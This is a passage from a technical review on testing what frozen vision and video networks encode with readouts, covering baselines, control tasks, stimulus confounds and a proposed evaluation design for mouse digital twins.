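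| Bakhtiari and colleagues | Dots moving in four directions | Linear readout of each pathway | Untrained network | Mouse brain areas, for similarity only | Just under 40% at 20% coherence (guessing 25%) |
| Akbarinia and colleagues | Gratings and blanks | Linear readout trained on photographs | Networks with other training goals | Human CSF | Human-like curves in every type of architecture |
| Cai and colleagues | Gabor patches, gratings, noise | Feature distance | Raw pixels | Human thresholds | Gabor detection: 0.44 for DINOv2, 0.47 for raw pixels |
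| Reith and Wandell | Gratings and other patterns in photon noise | Fully trained network | Linear classifier on pixels | Ideal observer | Gratings: 3% below the ideal sensitivity |
| Hernández-Cámara and colleagues | Filtered noise | "Yes" or "no" in words | Blank images, but no false-alarm rate | Human CSF | Correlation with the human curve: 0.31 to 0.86 |
| Tangemann and colleagues | Objects made of moving dots | Segmentation network on frozen motion features | Same objects in ordinary video | People, on a related task | Overlap: 0.600 for motion energy, 0.381 for the best flow model |
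| Lee and colleagues | One moving shape | Linear readout and multiple-choice answer | Guessing | None | LLaVA-Video-7B: 95.3% and 27.6% (guessing 25%) |

Baselines such as an untrained network or a readout from raw pixels help to show where a readout score comes from, and a reference such as the accuracy of mice shows how good the score is. Lima and colleagues report none of these comparisons for the mouse twins.

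### What success and failure can mean

A network with fixed weights and no internal noise always turns the same image into the same features, so it cannot add information about which image it received. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this principle, called the data-processing inequality, to language networks. For an image X, features f(X) and a property T such as orientation, it takes the form

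I(T; f(X)) ≤ I(T; X)

Here I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The features cannot contain any information about a particular grating that is not already in its pixels, although training stores general knowledge about images in the weights, which can help a network interpret the grating.

Computing orientation means putting it into a form that a simple readout can use. The pixels of a clear grating determine its orientation almost completely, yet a linear readout of them cannot exceed 75% accuracy in the two-class task with random phase. If a linear readout of the network's features exceeds 75%, the network has made orientation easier to read out linearly.

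A readout score also sets only a lower limit on the information in a model's features. Identifying one of eight equally common orientations takes 3 bits. The best twin's accuracy was 77.6%, so by Fano's inequality, a standard result that links errors to uncertainty, its features carry at least 1.6 bits about orientation and could carry all 3.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate readout they can find, however complex, because it gives the tightest limit on the information present. This is good advice for measuring information, but, as Vila-Tomás and colleagues argued about the retina, researchers can learn little from that information about what a system has achieved. Pimentel and colleagues recognise this problem and call for a formal definition of "ease of extraction". Until there is one, the success of a simple readout serves as a rough measure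 of ease.

A successful readout does not show that the model uses the property. In video language models, for example, a readout can recover a property that the model's answers do not reflect. If a readout fails, the network may have discarded the property or encoded it in a form that needs a nonlinear readout. The readout may also have had too little training, or the stimuli may be too unlike anything the network has learned to process.

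### Contours that frozen networks miss

Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, show how much a conclusion can depend on whether the network stays frozen. Their images contain 256 Gabor patches on a slightly irregular grid. In half of the images, 12 patches line up along a smooth path, which people see as a contour. Each of these images is paired with one that has the same patches in the same places, except that those 12 have random orientations, so a network cannot use the position or density of the patches to tell the two images apart.

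A linear readout had to tell the two kinds of image apart, with 50% correct by guessing. These are the best results from any layer:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, untrained | At most 60% |
| AlexNet, trained to label photographs | 68% |
| ResNet-50, trained to label photographs | About 69% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained | 58% |
| AlexNet, trained on photographs and then on contours | 94.3% |

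The last row shows that networks without feedback connections can link patches into a contour. A researcher with only the frozen results might have concluded that they cannot. Doshi and colleagues also found that the size of the image region each unit responds to matters. They built versions of AlexNet whose units in the fifth convolutional layer respond to regions only 11 to 33 pixels wide, instead of 195. These versions labelled photographs nearly as well as the original, but after contour training they reached only 52% to 71% from that layer, compared with 89% for the original.

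The same mistake had already occurred in research on "uncrowding". People find it harder to judge the offset between two short lines when a shape surrounds them, but easier again when more copies of the shape appear alongside. Earlier researchers found no such recovery in frozen networks and attributed this to the lack of feedback. Doshi and colleagues also found none in a frozen VGG19. But when they trained all its weights on images in which the lines and shapes did not overlap, some of the trained networks showed the recovery on overlapping images. Only about two of the seven networks that learned the task showed it clearly, so a single training run could have supported either conclusion.

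High accuracy did not make the contour networks human-like, either. Doshi and colleagues compared them with 78 people on 1,000 pairs of images. A network trained on contours of every curvature detected strongly curved ones better than people did, and its evidence for a contour correlated only weakly with human accuracy across the pairs (r = 0.19). Training only on gentle curves, with 20 degrees between neighbouring patches, raised the correlation to 0.77, close to the limit of 0.79 set by the variability of the human data.

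### Untrained networks and raw pixels

An untrained copy of the network shows how much a readout can achieve with the architecture alone. Random filters respond to some orientations more than others, and setting their negative outputs to zero gives the readout nonlinear features to combine. In the contour task, AlexNet scored 18 percentage points above guessing. Up to 10 of those points were available before the network was trained, and training it on photographs added about eight.

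The mouse suite needs this control because its eight encoders differ in architecture. If untrained copies ranked in the same order on orientation as the trained twins, the differences between the twins would be weak evidence of what each had learned from the neurons. Lima and colleagues needed one to five hours on a single graphics card to evaluate each architecture, so testing untrained copies of all eight would add at most 40 hours and require no further training.

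A readout from raw pixels rules out a different explanation, that the image already contains the answer in a simple form. This baseline matters more for some of the three mouse tasks than for others. The orientation and motion tasks limit what a linear readout of pixels can achieve, but the contrast task may not, because a fixed template could detect the patch if its phase never changes. In that case, the twins' best contrast score of 0.908 could be no higher than the pixel score.

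### Arbitrary labels

A flexible readout may learn the task itself instead of relying on how the network has organised its features. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this, using a language network called ELMo. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A readout can succeed at this only by memorising the label of each word. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

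| Readout | Parts of speech | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three readouts are equally good at the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost any labelling, so its success is the weakest evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. With a linear readout, ELMo's first layer gives slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is lower (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which would help with both real and control labels.

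With gratings, if the experimenter shuffles the labels of individual images, any readout's accuracy on new images falls to chance because there is no rule to learn. Shuffling can reveal a leak between the training and test sets, but it doesn't measure how much a readout can memorise. A better control for the orientation task would be to divide the training gratings into 40 kinds, one for each combination of eight orientation bins and five spatial frequencies, and assign each kind to one of eight classes at random. If a readout learned these classes as easily as the real ones, the features would distinguish the 40 kinds of grating without grouping them by orientation.

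Pimentel and colleagues reject the premise of the control task. They argue that a readout learning a task is no different from the features encoding it, because the readout can only learn what the features contain. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on arbitrary labels fell substantially when the features came from a random network, so the control score depends on the features as well as the readout. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the features is equivalent to randomising the labels. Selectivity can still be useful, but a single figure can't cleanly separate the readout's contribution from the network's, so it is best reported alongside the scores of an untrained network.

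### Readout size, training data and feature scale

Every network in a comparison should have the same number of features and training examples. The mouse suite meets this condition, and its learning curves also show how quickly each readout learns. The contour study meets it less well because AlexNet's layers differ in size. Doshi and colleagues warn that the transformer's 58% may partly reflect too little data or unsuitable settings for training its readout.

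Description length measures a readout's accuracy and speed of learning together. Suppose a sender transmits the classes of 20,000 gratings to a receiver who has only their features. Without the features, this takes 3 bits per grating, or 60,000 in total. If both sides retrain the same readout after each batch, later classes take fewer bits, and features that reveal orientation after a few examples reduce the total most. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) recommends this kind of measure because it does not require tuning the readout for selectivity.

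A readout score also depends on the scale of the features. If one feature varies a hundred times less than another, it needs a weight a hundred times larger to have the same effect. Plain gradient descent also changes that weight a hundred times more slowly, so training may end before the weight is large enough. Lima and colleagues rescaled the features only for motion, so some of the difference in orientation accuracy between SqueezeNet and the encoder of Xu and colleagues could come from the scale of their outputs. Rescaling the features in all three tasks would show whether it does.

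### Accurate readouts that barely respond

A readout can pass all of these controls and still rely on something that merely accompanies the property of interest. The orientation task guards against one version of this problem by testing the readout at spatial frequencies it was not trained on. Doshi and colleagues checked for another version, in which a network might detect contours from the similar orientations of neighbouring patches without using their alignment. They shifted the patches sideways off the path by up to eight pixels, half the width of a patch, which left the neighbours close together and similarly oriented. Accuracy fell almost to chance, so the network did depend on the alignment.

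Natural recordings make such shortcuts hard to notice. Kim, Son and colleagues demonstrated this in *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy Can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts* (September 2026), using vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. They trained linear readouts on the frozen features of two such models, SmolVLA and OpenVLA, to estimate how far a simulated robot had opened a drawer. During normal operation the drawer moves with the arm, so a readout could estimate the drawer's position from the arm's.

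Kim and colleagues then separated the two. They held the robot in one of four poses, set the drawer to six positions over a range of 160 millimetres, and measured the gain:

gain = (change in predicted position) / (change in true position)

A faithful readout has a gain of 1, and a readout that ignores the drawer has a gain of 0.

| Model | Average error, normal operation | Average error, controlled positions | Gain |
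|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 5.6 mm | 74.2 mm | 0.18 |
| OpenVLA | 3.9 mm | 75.9 mm | 0.15 |

When the drawer moved by its full 160 millimetres, the predictions moved by only about 29 and 24 millimetres. The average error of 75 millimetres is also worse than the 51 millimetres that would come from answering "100 millimetres" every time. For a faucet handle, the gains were even lower, at 0.02 and 0.05. More flexible readouts had the same problem, and so did features from general image models such as DINOv3.

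Part of the error came from what the readouts had learned. When Kim and colleagues replaced 36 natural training images with 36 controlled ones showing the same drawer positions, the error fell on controlled images but rose on natural ones. The frozen features must therefore have contained more information about the drawer than the first readouts used. But an open drawer with the arm in an unusual place is also unusual input for both the model and the readout, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that unfamiliarity from reliance on the arm. All the tests were in simulation. The pattern did not appear for a mug that the robot could move freely, because the readout was already inaccurate in normal operation, with an average error of 128 millimetres.

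Synthetic gratings avoid this problem because the experimenter samples orientation, phase and contrast independently. Neural prediction scores and readouts trained on natural film are vulnerable to it.

### Changing the features

To learn whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the features and see what happens to its output, as Lee and colleagues did by stretching the direction signal in a video language model. Another of their experiments shows that locating a fault does not always reveal where to fix it. Using readouts, they located the failure at the last position before the answer. Applying their extra training goal at that position lowered average accuracy on synthetic clips from 79.3% to 27.7%, but applying it much earlier, where visual features enter the language model, raised accuracy to 85.9%.

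Intervening on a digital twin would be straightforward. A researcher could take the encoder's 108 outputs, remove the directions that the orientation readout uses, run the rest of the twin as usual, and measure how far the neural prediction score falls. As a control, they could remove the same number of randomly chosen directions. Training the same readout on the predicted neural responses would test whether information about orientation reaches the twin's output.

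The robot study shows why such tests need careful interpretation. Changing the robot's appearance altered both the readout's estimate and the robot's first movement, but did not measurably change how far the object moved at the start. On a stove task, the readout responded weakly although the robot usually succeeded. The readout is the experimenter's tool, and the model may obtain the same information in another way.

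### Are synthetic stimuli too unlike natural scenes?

Neither mice nor image models learned to see from drifting dots on a grey screen, so a low score on such stimuli could simply mean that they are unfamiliar. Doshi and colleagues offer this as one possible reason why their frozen networks failed. They suggest that adapting a network to the look of the stimuli might be enough, without teaching it the task. Researchers could easily test this by continuing a network's original training with unlabelled images of randomly oriented patches, freezing it again, and checking whether a readout can now find contours.

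The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made the opposing case in a 2023 review, arguing that deep networks fail to reproduce many findings about human vision or have never been tested on them. They then helped build *MindSet*, which supplies images for 30 psychological experiments. The toolbox's March 2026 paper criticises benchmarks that rely on natural images because several cues vary together in such images. A network that recognises objects by texture can predict the activity of a brain that recognises them by shape, since a cat's shape usually comes with a cat's fur. The paper cites evidence that image backgrounds, rather than the objects, largely drive the predictions of V4 and IT activity on Brain-Score.

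Bowers and colleagues ran nine of the experiments on 15 networks, most of which do well on Brain-Score. Like people, the networks treated a partly hidden shape as complete and were more sensitive to changes that hold from any viewpoint than to changes that depend on the viewpoint. They showed no consistent sign of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads change the apparent length of a line. They were also much worse than people at recognising objects in modified line drawings, even when any of a network's top five answers could count as correct. These results come from whichever layer showed the largest effect, which makes finding an effect more likely. Some of the human-like results did not hold up on closer analysis.

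The case for controlled experiments is stronger for a model of human vision, because people can recognise line drawings or moving dots without special training. The objection is stronger for a digital twin trained on film from a single arena, because nobody expects such a twin to work everywhere. Even then, the objection mainly affects how to interpret failure, because a twin that succeeds on unfamiliar gratings has passed a harder test than one that succeeds on familiar film.

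Researchers can also use stimuli that fall between the two kinds, as Lee and colleagues did by adding realistic objects and backgrounds separately. A similar series for orientation might run from gratings to striped objects to natural textures with a known dominant orientation.

### A minimal design

A sound suite could be fairly small. For digital twins of the mouse, it would need the following:

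1. Draw the property of interest independently of every nuisance variable, and test the readout on nuisance values that it did not train on.
2. Apply the same readout to the trained network, an untrained copy and the raw pixels, with all features rescaled in the same way.
3. Train each readout on several amounts of data, and give it an arbitrary labelling of the same stimuli to learn.
4. Repeat the whole procedure for several training runs of each network, since the contour and uncrowding results show how much a single run can mislead.
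5. Report the full psychometric function, with hits and false alarms separately, so that the readout's criterion does not affect the comparison.
6. Compare the scores with an ideal observer and with mice. Suitable experiments exist for contrast. *Heterogeneity and dynamics of cortical populations coding visual detection* (2015) describes eight mice that licked to report gratings at contrasts of 0.5%, 2%, 8% and 32%, with blank and full-contrast trials to measure false alarms and lapses. The twins would have to receive the same drifting gratings.
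7. Remove the features that the readout relies on, and measure the effect on the predicted neural activity.
8. Include at least one set of natural or nearly natural stimuli in which the same property varies under the experimenter's control.
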